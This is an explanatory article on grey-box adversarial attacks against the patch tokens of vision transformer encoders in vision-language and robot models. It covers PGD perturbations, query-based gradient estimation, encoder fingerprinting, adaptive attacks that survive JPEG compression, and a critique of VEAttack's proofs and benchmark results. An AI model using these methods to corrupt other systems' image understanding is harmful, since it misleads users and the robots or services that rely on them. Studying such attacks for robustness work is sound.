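# Grey-box attacks on patch representations in vision transformers

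## Patch tokens, attention and adversarial examples

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector and uses attention to exchange information between the vectors. The vector for each patch at a given layer is called a patch token. Many systems use a ViT as their vision encoder, the part that turns an image into tokens for another component, such as a classifier or a language model that answers questions about the image.

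In a grey-box attack on patch representations, the attacker knows or can read the encoder but has no access to the rest of the system. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the encoder produces corrupted patch tokens, which give every later component a wrong description of the image. A classic adversarial example aims more narrowly to make a classifier output the wrong class.

### From pixels to patch tokens

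*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, which applies the transformer, an architecture for text, to images with as few changes as possible. A ViT with 14-pixel patches divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in total. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers.

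The network multiplies those 588 numbers by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to get a vector of fixed length (1,024 in the "Large" ViT). This step is linear and local, so a change to one patch's pixels changes that patch's vector in proportion and does not affect the other 255 vectors.

The network then puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, bringing its length to 257. This token starts out identical for every image. The network also adds a learned position embedding to each vector, because otherwise it would have no information about the order of the patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that position embeddings modestly improved few-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from about 61% to 64%.

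The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (24 in ViT-Large). In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network (an MLP) processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it. These additions, called residual connections, carry information from each patch directly through the layers in its own token. The encoder outputs one final class token and 256 final patch tokens, which still correspond to places in the grid but now also carry information from the rest of the image.

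### How attention mixes tokens

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that ViTs still use:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The layer uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector for each token. Q, K and V stack these vectors for all the tokens. The query represents what a token should take in, the key represents what it can be matched on, and the value is the content it passes on. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, including its own. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the class token has a weight of 0.30 on a patch with a dog's ear and 0.001 on a patch of sky, the ear's value is weighted 300 times as heavily as the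 sky's.

In the formula, d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Dot products tend to grow in magnitude as d increases. Vaswani and colleagues divided them by √d because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. ViT-Large has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, so it produces 384 tables of attention weights for the example image, each 257 by 257. A claim that an attack shifted "the attention" of a ViT must therefore specify a layer and a head, or a rule for combining the tables.

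Attention also has no built-in distance limit. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head attended, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image while others stayed local. A pixel change in one corner can therefore affect all 257 tokens after a single layer. The class token starts with no information about the image and receives all of it through attention, including any corrupted information.

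### Classifiers and language models read different tokens

In the original design, a classifier maps the final class token to one score per class. The 256 final patch tokens go unused, although their earlier versions shaped the class token. This is a convention more than a necessity, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that classifying the average of the patch tokens worked about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate.

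Vision-language models, which answer in text about an image, usually take the patch tokens as input. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model whose vision encoder is the ViT-L/14 from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. A projector, here a single learned matrix W, maps the encoder's grid of patch tokens Z to H = WZ, whose vectors have the same dimension as the language model's word embeddings. The language model receives these vectors as visual tokens, in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024), and generates its answer word by word.

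The later LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer MLP projector and a 336-pixel image encoder, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). With 14-pixel patches, this gives 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens instead of 256. Liu and colleagues also mention more complex connectors, such as Flamingo's gated cross-attention and BLIP-2's Q-former. An attack that works through a linear projector may not work as well through these connectors.

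Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights frozen through both stages of training, so LLaVA contains CLIP's published encoder unaltered. Anyone can download that encoder, which makes grey-box access realistic. In *VEAttack*, a grey-box attack on vision-language models, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that CLIP outputs both a class token and patch tokens, and that these models typically rely on the patch tokens. In such models, an attack on the class token would target an output that the language model never receives, and would damage the patch tokens only as a side effect.

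### Adversarial examples and the pixel budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

In this classic label-flipping attack, x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. The classification loss L rises as the model gives the correct class less probability. The attacker adds the perturbation δ to the pixels, and the perturbation budget ε caps its size.

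Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales it to the range from 0 to 1 before passing it to the network. A budget of 4/255 therefore allows a shift of at most four levels, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 116 and 124. The cap applies to each value separately and does not limit how many change, so all 150,528 colour values in the example image may shift at once. Viewers rarely notice such a small change. The attack works because the attacker coordinates the shifts, choosing each one for its effect on the loss.

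The usual way to find a good δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD (here it climbs, since the attacker wants a higher loss). One step is

x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇L))

The attacker runs the current image through the model, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to get the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction in which changing each colour value would raise the loss. Each value moves in that direction by the step size α. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The projection Π then returns any value that has gone outside the budget to the edge of the budget. Mei and colleagues use steps of 1/255 and 100 iterations. With a budget of 4/255, a red value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 121, 122, 123 and 124. The fifth step would take it to 125, but the projection returns it to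 124. The gradient can also change sign between steps, because all the other pixels are changing too.

Repeating an attack step can make an attack much more effective. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked ImageNet classifiers with full (white-box) access and a budget of 0.062, or about 16/255. Of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, ViT-L/16 still classified 27.9% correctly after a one-step attack but none after PGD, which repeats the step. The other ViTs tested also fell to 0% under PGD, as did the convolutional networks (the older standard design for vision), so the ViT architecture gave no protection of its own. The budget was four times the 4/255 common in work on vision-language models, so these figures do not carry over to that setting.

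To examine how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from a classification loss on MNIST and CIFAR10, two sets of very small images, so it is suggestive at best for an attack on the tokens of a large encoder.

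The PGD step can use any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the pixels, not only a classification loss. For example, the attacker can use the distance between clean and attacked patch tokens, an attention weight, or a score in a heat map. A representation attack optimises internal features in this way, with no label in its objective.

In all these cases the attacker normally changes pixels, which in turn changes the tokens. The system computes its own tokens from the image it receives, so the attacker can only produce token values that result from a permitted change to the pixels. Phrases such as "perturbing the patch tokens" describe the attacker's objective rather than what the attacker edits. Mei and colleagues at one point write δ as though they added it to the tokens, but their procedure adds it to the image.

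A patch token is also easy to confuse with an adversarial patch, which is a visible region of the image whose pixels the attacker sets freely, such as a printed sticker in front of a camera. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a defence against such stickers, assumes that the region covers at most about 5% of the image. In the 224-pixel example, a square of that size is roughly 50 by 50 pixels and overlaps between 16 and 25 of the ViT's patches, depending on how it lines up with the grid. An attacker limited by a pixel budget uses no adversarial patch, but can alter every patch token by making very small changes across the whole image.

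### Attribution maps

An attribution map is a heat map showing how much each region of an image contributed to a model's output. For the example ViT, it may be a 16 by 16 grid of scores, enlarged and laid over the image. People use these maps to check whether a model relied on the object or on something in the background, which gives an attacker a reason to falsify them.

An attention weight is a token's share of one update in one head of one layer, so it does not directly measure how much a patch affects the model's prediction. It does not account for the size of the token's value vector or what later layers do with it, and it is not specific to any class. After the first layer, it does not correspond to a single patch either, because each token already contains information from other patches.

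In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested whether attention weights reflect the importance of input words in a small six-layer text model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these importance scores with the class token's attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

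Their remedy, attention rollout, is the first of three families of attribution methods relevant here. For each layer, it averages the attention tables over the heads and mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix to account for the residual connections. It then multiplies the resulting matrices for all layers together. Suppose the token for patch A puts a weight of 0.5 on patch B in layer 1, and the class token puts 0.3 on A in layer 2. Halving gives 0.25 and 0.15, so the path from B through A to the class token contributes 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. Rollout adds up all such paths, and the class token's row of the final product is the map. Some versions, such as the one in *GMAR* (2025), leave out the halving, which changes the map's overall scale but not its pattern.

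Rollout did much better on the verb task, with a correlation of 0.71 at the last layer. Abnar and Zuidema also compared the same kinds of scores with input gradients on a second text model, trained for sentiment, and no method exceeded 0.14. Neither test involved images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout to draw maps for a ViT, but only as illustrations. Rollout also leaves out the values and the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention propagates information, not of exactly how the token vectors evolve.

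Gradient-based maps show how strongly the score of a chosen class would respond to a small change in each pixel, token or internal feature. They use the same backward computation as PGD. Grad-CAM, a well-known example, weights a network's internal feature maps by such gradients. Because the gradients depend on the chosen class, a photograph of a dog and a cat yields one map for "dog" and another for "cat". Rollout yields the same map for both because it is not class-specific, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out.

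Relevance propagation also starts from an output score but distributes it instead of differentiating it. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, under rules that aim to keep the total constant, until the score has been shared out over the patches. Some methods combine these approaches. *GMAR* uses gradients to weight the attention heads before rollout, and other methods combine relevance propagation with attention gradients. Rollout needs only the encoder's attention weights, whereas a class-specific gradient or relevance map needs the part of the model that produces the class score, which a grey-box attacker may not have.

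## What a grey-box attacker can see, compute and change

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, what access they have to the running system, which changes they may make to the input and what they want to achieve. "Grey-box" describes only the attacker's knowledge, and researchers disagree about how much knowledge it includes. Two grey-box attacks can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to carry out.

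### Knowledge, access, permitted change and goal

VEAttack (Mei et al.) gives the attacker the vision encoder's weights and the image, but not the projector, the language model, the user's question or the correct answer. The attacker can therefore compute everything the encoder computes, including all patch tokens, all attention weights and an attention rollout map. The attacker cannot see the language model's attention weights on the visual tokens, and can see its answer only if they can also query the system.

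Getting an image into a system and reading its output are separate kinds of access, and an attacker may have only the first. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) points out that many systems process content from strangers, for example when they summarise web pages, handle email or search databases with many contributors. An attacker can reach such a system by posting an image online.

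Some attacks need much closer access. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacks a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It computes a new perturbation for every camera frame, so the attacker has to alter the frames on their way from the camera to the model. Each iteration takes about 0.06 seconds on a high-end processor, so six iterations take roughly a third of a second per frame. The simulator used in the experiments can wait that long, but a moving robot may not be able to.

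The attacker can usually change every pixel value by up to a fixed limit, such as 2/255 or 4/255 in VEAttack. The alternative is an adversarial patch. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a patch of 81 by 81 pixels, about 6.5% of the input.

An attack's success can depend as much on the attacker's goal as on what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack only has to make the tokens wrong, whereas a targeted attack has to make them resemble those of a chosen image or text. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested both kinds on four open vision-language models, with the same encoder access and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. A separate language model judged whether the resulting descriptions had changed in the intended way. The untargeted attack succeeded on at least 93% of images for every model, while the targeted attack's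 success rate ranged from 2% to 41% across the models.

### What "grey-box" means to different authors

AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025), classifies attacker knowledge separately from goals and capabilities. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge but may be able to send queries. Grey-box covers everything in between, and NIST does not subdivide it. For example, a grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Another common assumption is that the attacker knows the feature representation and has data similar to the training data.

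NIST defines white-box access more strictly than is usual. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) requires only access to the parameters, architecture and gradients. An attacker who has all of a vision-language model's weights but none of its training data would therefore be white-box under the survey's definition and grey-box under NIST's. NIST's three definitions come from the part of its taxonomy on predictive AI. The part on generative AI covers attackers' goals and capabilities but has no section on their knowledge.

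In attacks on vision-language models, grey-box usually means that the attacker has the encoder's weights and gradients but cannot see the rest of the system. VEAttack is an example, and Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term the same way in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*. In ADVLA, Zhang and colleagues also give the attacker the projector's weights, and hide only the language model and the action head, which outputs the robot's movements.

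Other authors call encoder access white-box. Zini and colleagues use the term because their attacker has full access to the encoder, although their method never uses the projector or the language model. Their label describes access to the component under attack, whereas Mei and colleagues' label describes access to the whole system. The attacker can compute the same gradients under either label. The difference matters when comparing results, because an attack that Zini and colleagues call white-box needs much less access than one that computes gradients through the entire model.

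Ye and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the architecture or can read intermediate features, but lacks full knowledge of the weights or gradients. Their formal definition is narrower because it lists only inputs, outputs and the architecture. It would omit an attacker who gets patch tokens or attention maps from a service that withholds its weights, even though their verbal description covers that case.

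They also mention an attacker who trains a surrogate to imitate the target. Mei et al. and Ai et al. class surrogate attacks as black-box because the attacker has no inside knowledge of the victim. The distinction between black-box and grey-box is less clear when the surrogate is closely related to the victim's encoder, such as the public encoder that the deployer fine-tuned.

In older work on defences, a grey-box attacker knew the model but not the defence around it, such as a step that cleans each image before it reaches the network. This is compatible with NIST's scheme, in which a white-box attacker also knows the defences.

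| Who | Term | What the attacker has | What stays hidden or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Grey-box | Anything between minimal and full knowledge | Varies |
| Mei and colleagues (VEAttack) | Grey-box | Encoder weights, the image | Projector, language model, questions, labels |
| Zhang and colleagues (ADVLA) | Grey-box | Encoder and projector weights, features, attention maps, gradients | Language model, action head |
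| Ai and colleagues | Grey-box | Access to the vision encoder | Rest of the model |
| Zini and colleagues | White-box | Full access to the vision encoder | Projector, language model |
| Zhang and colleagues (*Adversarial Illusions*) | White-box | Encoder architecture, weights and gradients | Downstream tasks |
| Lu and colleagues | White-box access to the encoder | Public encoder weights, preprocessing, six example frames | Later parts of the robot model |
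| Ye and colleagues | Grey-box | Architecture or intermediate features; possibly a trained surrogate | Full weights and gradients |
| Older work on defences | Grey-box | The model | The defence |

### Exact gradients from known weights

An attacker who holds the encoder's weights can compute gradients exactly, but only as far as the patch tokens. Suppose that L is a loss on the system's final answer. It depends on the pixels x only through the patch tokens Z, so the chain rule gives

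∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇_Z L

J contains the derivative of every token value with respect to every pixel value. The image and the encoder's weights fully determine it. The other factor, ∇_Z L, is the direction in which a small change to the tokens would raise the loss on the answer fastest. It depends on the projector, the language model, the question and the correct answer, so a VEAttack-style attacker cannot compute it.

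The attacker replaces the missing factor with a direction that depends only on the tokens, such as the one that moves them away from their clean values. While a white-box attacker can look for the token changes that most harm a particular answer, a grey-box attacker can only look for large changes, or changes towards another image's tokens, and rely on the later components to pass the damage on. An advantage is that the resulting image does not depend on any one question. An attacker who also knows the projector, as in ADVLA, knows one more step of the chain but still lacks the language model.

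For the 256 patch tokens of LLaVA's encoder, with 1,024 values each, J would have about 39 billion entries. The attacker does not need to compute J in full, because a single backward pass gives the product of Jᵀ with any chosen vector. This pass also takes little computation compared with one through the full system. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models that Zini and colleagues tested, and 0.9% in a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen with the same encoder. The attacker can do all of this offline, so the deployer sees no unusual queries before the finished image arrives.

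### Estimated gradients from returned features

Without the weights, the attacker cannot backpropagate through the encoder. If a service returns features, however, the attacker can define a loss on them and measure how it changes when the image is altered slightly. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) describes one such loss, the Euclidean distance between feature vectors, for networks that return features instead of class scores.

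The direct way to estimate the gradient is to change one pixel value at a time. For pixel value i, the attacker raises it by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and takes the slope between the two results:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is an image that is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and an attack with 100 steps takes about 30 million. Because each query returns all the features, the same measurements also give the gradient of any other loss on those features at that image. Each step changes the image, so the attacker has to repeat the measurements for the next one.

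Random directions are much cheaper. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, treated public encoders as services that return only an embedding, a feature vector for the whole image, and estimated the gradient as

∇L(x) ≈ (D/S) Σₛ [L(x + h·μₛ) − L(x − h·μₛ)] / 2h · μₛ

D is the number of pixel values, S is the number of directions, and each μₛ is a random direction of length 1 that changes all the pixels. The attacker uses two queries to find the slope of the loss along each direction, then multiplies each direction by its slope and averages the results, so the steepest directions contribute most. The factor D corrects the scale, because a random direction in so many dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

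Fu and colleagues used 100 directions per step and 100 steps, which takes 200 queries per step and 20,000 per image. That is less than a tenth of the queries needed for one coordinate-wise gradient, but the estimate is very noisy. With 100 random directions among 150,528 dimensions, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is typically about √(100/150,528), or 0.026, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each step still reduces the distance to the chosen embedding on average, which is enough if the attacker can take many steps.

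This reduction in queries is well established for classifiers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, including coordinate-wise ones, needed on the order of millions of queries. Its random-direction method estimates gradients two to three orders of magnitude more efficiently than earlier methods, then uses them in ordinary PGD.

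There is much less evidence for services that return features. Fu and colleagues started from random noise and let every pixel take any value, so their query count does not show that the method would work within a budget of 4/255. They also matched only one embedding per image. Estimating gradients for a grid of patch tokens under a small budget is possible in principle, but they did not test it.

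In *Adversarial Illusions*, Zhang and colleagues attacked Amazon's Titan, a commercial service that returned one embedding per image. They tried to bring the embedding of an image close to that of an unrelated text label. Instead of estimating gradients, they used random search, proposing random changes to the image and keeping those that improved the loss. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, this succeeded on 30% of 50 images, at an average of 20,919 queries each. Starting from perturbations computed on open surrogate encoders raised the rate to 42%, although only 3% of those perturbations worked on Titan without further queries.

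Amazon charged $0.00006 for each image submitted at the time, so the search without surrogates cost about $1.26 per attacked image. Estimating one gradient coordinate by coordinate would have cost about $18.

Success here meant that the target label became the closest label to the image, which takes only a modest shift. In a test on ImageBind, an open encoder that the team treated as a black box, the same kind of search succeeded on 98% of images by that measure. When a second model generated new pictures from the altered embeddings, none had the target label as the top prediction. Running the search for the full 100,000 queries raised the share that did to 38%. Enough queries to fool a nearest-label classifier may therefore be far too few to control a model that generates output from the features.

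When a service returns only text, each query gives the attacker even less information. Ai and colleagues add random noise to a region of the image, check whether the text moves in the desired direction, and average the noise patterns that helped. Each trial gives a yes or no instead of a slope. Their attack shows that black-box attackers can still make progress, but they can't see the patch tokens.

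### How realistic encoder access is

Ai and colleagues call white-box and grey-box assumptions "excessively idealistic" because real services do not share model details with their users. This objection is fair when a company trains its own encoder and keeps it private, but weaker when a system contains a public encoder, as LLaVA does. Zini and colleagues defend their threat model by noting that many competitive vision-language models are open. Ye and colleagues add that developers commonly leave the encoder frozen during fine-tuning, so the public copy still matches the one in use.

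TAPDreamer tests reuse directly by attacking world action models, which predict how a scene will change along with the robot's actions. Lu and colleagues optimised one patch on a public encoder, using six frames from a single task and no queries to the victim models. The patch cut one model's success on 40 simulated tasks from 97.65% to zero. The same patch also cut success to 1.45% and 1.00% in two configurations of another model. Random patches of the same size left all three above 80%. The encoder was a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a grid of vectors, rather than a ViT. The result supports the claim that reuse exposes several systems at once, but provides little evidence of how ViTs would respond.

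A deployer can make the attacker's copy less accurate, for example by changing the preprocessing. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the system normalises images and combines camera views. In the white-box part of *Adversarial Illusions*, Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression before the encoder cut the success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP, another open encoder, when the attack did not account for it. When the attackers included an approximation of JPEG in their optimisation, success after compression was 88% and 94%, respectively. Most of the protection depended on the attackers not knowing about the compression, so it would last only as long as the deployer could keep that step secret.

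Fine-tuning the encoder changes its gradients. AudioCLIP uses a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on audiovisual data, and Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations made on related open encoders transferred to a partially trained version but not to the final one. This is a single case with a convolutional encoder, so it does not establish how much fine-tuning would protect a ViT. It does suggest that knowing only the encoder's origin may help an attacker much less than the term "grey-box" implies.

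Hiding the encoder's identity is less reliable. Fu and colleagues developed their gradient estimates to find out which encoder a service uses. For each candidate encoder, they made five artificial images for each of 10 ordinary photographs. Each artificial image looked different from its photograph but had nearly the same embedding under that candidate. They then sent all the images to the service. If the service used the candidate, it would tend to treat an artificial image and its photograph alike, whereas a different encoder would usually give them different embeddings.

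They averaged the similarity of the service's outputs for each candidate and converted the averages to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each one lies from the mean. They named an encoder only if exactly one candidate scored above 1.7. With the six candidates in their classification tests, the highest possible z-score is about 2.04, so one candidate had to score well above the others. The method identified the encoder in most of the services they tested and never named a wrong one. Making the artificial images took a million queries to each candidate, at an estimated cost of no more than $100. They sent only 310 images to the service itself, which would be hard to pick out from normal traffic.

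The classification services in these tests used unmodified encoders, and the method can identify an encoder only if it is on the attacker's list. If the encoder is private or heavily fine-tuned, the attacker has to use a surrogate or queries instead.

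## Moving all patch tokens away from their clean values

VEAttack, which Mei and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is meant for an attacker who cannot compute the gradient of an answer. It makes the patch tokens as different as possible from their clean values.

### The procedure

The attacker first runs the clean image through the encoder and stores its patch tokens, Z, as a fixed reference. The attacker then adds a perturbation to the pixels, encodes the altered image to get new tokens Z̃, and computes the cosine similarity of the two:

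cos(Z̃, Z) = ⟨Z̃, Z⟩ / (‖Z̃‖ · ‖Z‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in Z̃ and Z. ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Z, a measure of its overall size. The similarity is 1 if Z̃ and Z point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Mei and colleagues' formula could mean one similarity for the whole grid or an average over tokens, and the reasoning below applies to both.

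The attacker then uses PGD to lower the similarity over 100 steps, without leaving the pixel budget.

The starting point matters, because at the clean image Z̃ equals Z and the similarity is already at its maximum of 1. A smooth function is flat at its maximum. The derivative with respect to the tokens is

∇cos = Z / (‖Z̃‖ · ‖Z‖) − cos(Z̃, Z) · Z̃ / ‖Z̃‖²

When Z̃ = Z, both terms equal Z/‖Z‖² and cancel. The pixel gradient is then zero as well, and since PGD moves each value by the sign of its gradient, the image would never change. (On a real computer, rounding errors may leave tiny gradients with arbitrary signs, which amounts to an accidental random start.)

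The usual remedy is to start PGD from a random point within the budget. The tokens then differ slightly from their clean values, so the gradient gives a direction that increases the difference. This gradient is small at first, but the size of PGD's steps doesn't depend on it. The noise only starts the search. Mei and colleagues found that Gaussian noise alone did little to mislead the models.

Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so the attack has to change the direction of the tokens. Doubling every token, for example, would leave the similarity at 1. If the similarity over the whole grid falls to c, where c is between 0 and 1, then ‖Z̃ − Z‖ is at least √(1 − c²) · ‖Z‖. At a similarity of 0.5, the tokens have changed by at least 87% of their original size. Mei and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.44 between the clean and attacked CLIP features of 500 images.

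### Attacks on the class token

The class token is an obvious alternative target, because CLIP computes its embedding of the whole image from it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used image embeddings for a targeted attack. They chose a false description, generated an image of it with a text-to-image model, and altered the pixels of an unrelated photograph until its embedding was close to that of the generated image. On one open CLIP encoder, the photographs' average similarity to the false description rose from 0.142 to 0.302, almost as high as the generated images' 0.313.

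A targeted attack like this can start from the clean image because the clean embedding differs from the target's, so the gradient is normally nonzero at the first step.

Mei and colleagues adapted the method into an untargeted baseline, AttackVLM-ii, which moves the class token away from its clean value. Their other main baseline, VT-Attack from *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), attacks the encoder's visual tokens, as VEAttack does, but measures the change with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probability distributions, or with mean squared error.

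### Proposition 1: a token change survives a linear projector

Mei and colleagues support their choice of target with two proofs. The first concerns a linear projector, which turns each patch token z into h = Wz. If the attack changes z to z̃, the projected token changes by

h̃ − h = W(z̃ − z)

The matrix W stretches or shrinks a vector by an amount that depends on the vector's direction. The smallest of these factors is the smallest singular value, σ_min, so the projected change is at least σ_min times as large as the original one. Squaring this inequality, adding it up over all the tokens and taking the square root gives

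‖H̃ − H‖ ≥ σ_min · ‖Z̃ − Z‖ ≥ σ_min · Δ

where Δ is a lower limit on how much the attack changed the patch tokens. The bound is useful only if σ_min is above zero, which means that W does not erase any direction completely. This is plausible for LLaVA, whose projector maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and so has room to preserve every direction. Mei and colleagues measured a σ_min of about 0.597 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With a linear projector, a token change of size 10 would then reach the language model with a size of at least 5.97.

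But LLaVA-1.5's projector, a two-layer MLP, is not linear. It applies the GELU function, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. It can also give the same output for different inputs. For example, −0.5 and −1.05 both become about −0.154.

An MLP can therefore shrink the difference between two tokens by more than one would predict from any single weight matrix, and no single σ_min applies to all inputs. The value of 0.597 may describe a matrix inside the projector, but it does not bound the whole projector. OpenFlamingo-9B, from the other model family in the main experiments, connects vision to language through cross-attention. So Proposition 1 covers the original LLaVA but none of the three models in VEAttack's main results.

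The difference would disappear entirely only if it cancelled in every hidden unit of the MLP at once, which is unlikely. Mei and colleagues also measured the changes and found that both the encoder's tokens and the projected tokens moved further as the pixel budget increased. These measurements are better evidence that the changes pass through the MLP than the proof is.

Even a valid bound on features would not bound the answers. The language model may respond very little to the directions in which the tokens moved, or the question may depend on something the attack left intact. In one failure that Mei and colleagues show, the model was asked for a monitor's brand, and the attack did not change the relevant information.

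### Proposition 2: the class token is an indirect route

The second proof estimates how much an attack on the class token disturbs the patch tokens. It uses a much simplified encoder with one attention layer, a residual connection and no MLP. All tokens attend to each other almost equally, so with n patch tokens and one class token, each attention weight is about 1/(n + 1). The value matrix stretches any vector by a factor of at most σ_V, which Mei and colleagues take to be close to 1.

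Suppose the attacker wants to change the layer's output for the class token by an amount D. The residual connection carries the class token's input to that output in full, whereas each patch contributes only through its small attention weight. The gradient therefore assigns a change of about D to the class token's input and only about σ_V · D/(n + 1) to each patch.

These input changes then pass forward through the layer. The output for a given patch changes through three routes, whose sizes are at most about:

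- σ_V · D/(n + 1) from the patch's own input, through the residual connection
- σ_V · D/(n + 1) from the class token, through attention
- σ_V² · D/(n + 1) from all the patches together, through attention

The total for one patch is (2σ_V + σ_V²) · D/(n + 1). Combining n equal changes into one overall size multiplies this by √n, so the ratio of the total patch-token change to D is at most about

(2σ_V + σ_V²) / √n

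With σ_V = 1, this ratio is 3/√n, or 0.19 for 256 patch tokens. Mei and colleagues write the numerator as 3 plus a term much smaller than 1. However, they measured σ_V = 1.23 for the value matrix in the encoder's last layer, which makes the numerator 3.97 and the ratio about 0.25. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 patch tokens, the two ratios are 0.125 and 0.17.

The simplifications matter more than these corrections. The proof covers only the last of ViT-Large's 24 layers and assumes that changes keep the same size through the others. In a real encoder, the class token starts at a fixed value, so it can reach the last layer changed only if the attack has already disturbed patch tokens in earlier layers. Attention is also often far from uniform. With 256 patches, a uniform weight is about 0.004. If the class token put a weight of 0.30 on one patch, much more of the attack would fall on that patch.

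The proof also compares attacks that change their targets by the same total amount D. Real attacks instead share the same pixel budget, which may change one class token by a very different total than it changes 256 patch tokens.

The last step, from patch tokens to projected tokens, is wrong because it divides the lower bound for one attack by the lower bound for the other, which does not limit the ratio of the actual changes. If one number is at least 1 and another is at least 5, the first may still be larger. A correct bound uses the projector's largest singular value, σ_max, and gives a ratio of at most (σ_max/σ_min) · 3/√n. For 256 tokens, this bound exceeds 1 when σ_max is more than about 5.3 times σ_min, and then no longer favours either target.

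Measurements give better support to the general idea that attacking the class token affects the patch tokens only indirectly. Mei and colleagues found that, at equal pixel budgets, attacking the class token moved both the patch tokens and the projected tokens much less than attacking the patch tokens directly did.

### Results on captions and questions

Mei and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OpenFlamingo-9B. They attacked 500 random images per benchmark but computed the clean scores on all images, so a small part of any difference between clean and attacked scores may come from sampling. The table gives averages over the three models at a budget of 4/255. CIDEr scores a caption by how many distinctive phrases it shares with captions written by people, and the score can exceed 100.

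| Benchmark and score | Clean | VT-Attack | AttackVLM-ii | VEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 104.8 | 18.0 | 21.2 | 5.8 |
| Flickr30k captions, CIDEr | 71.6 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 5.1 |
| TextVQA, accuracy (%) | 33.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| VQAv2, accuracy (%) | 66.2 | 26.5 | 45.0 | 36.3 |
| POPE, F1 (%) | 78.1 | 63.3 | 55.8 (recomputed) | 49.0 |

VEAttack reduced the score on COCO captions by 94.5% relative to the clean score. The 75.7% reduction that Mei and colleagues report for visual question answering is for TextVQA, which asks about text in images. On VQAv2, which has more general questions, the reduction was 45.2%.

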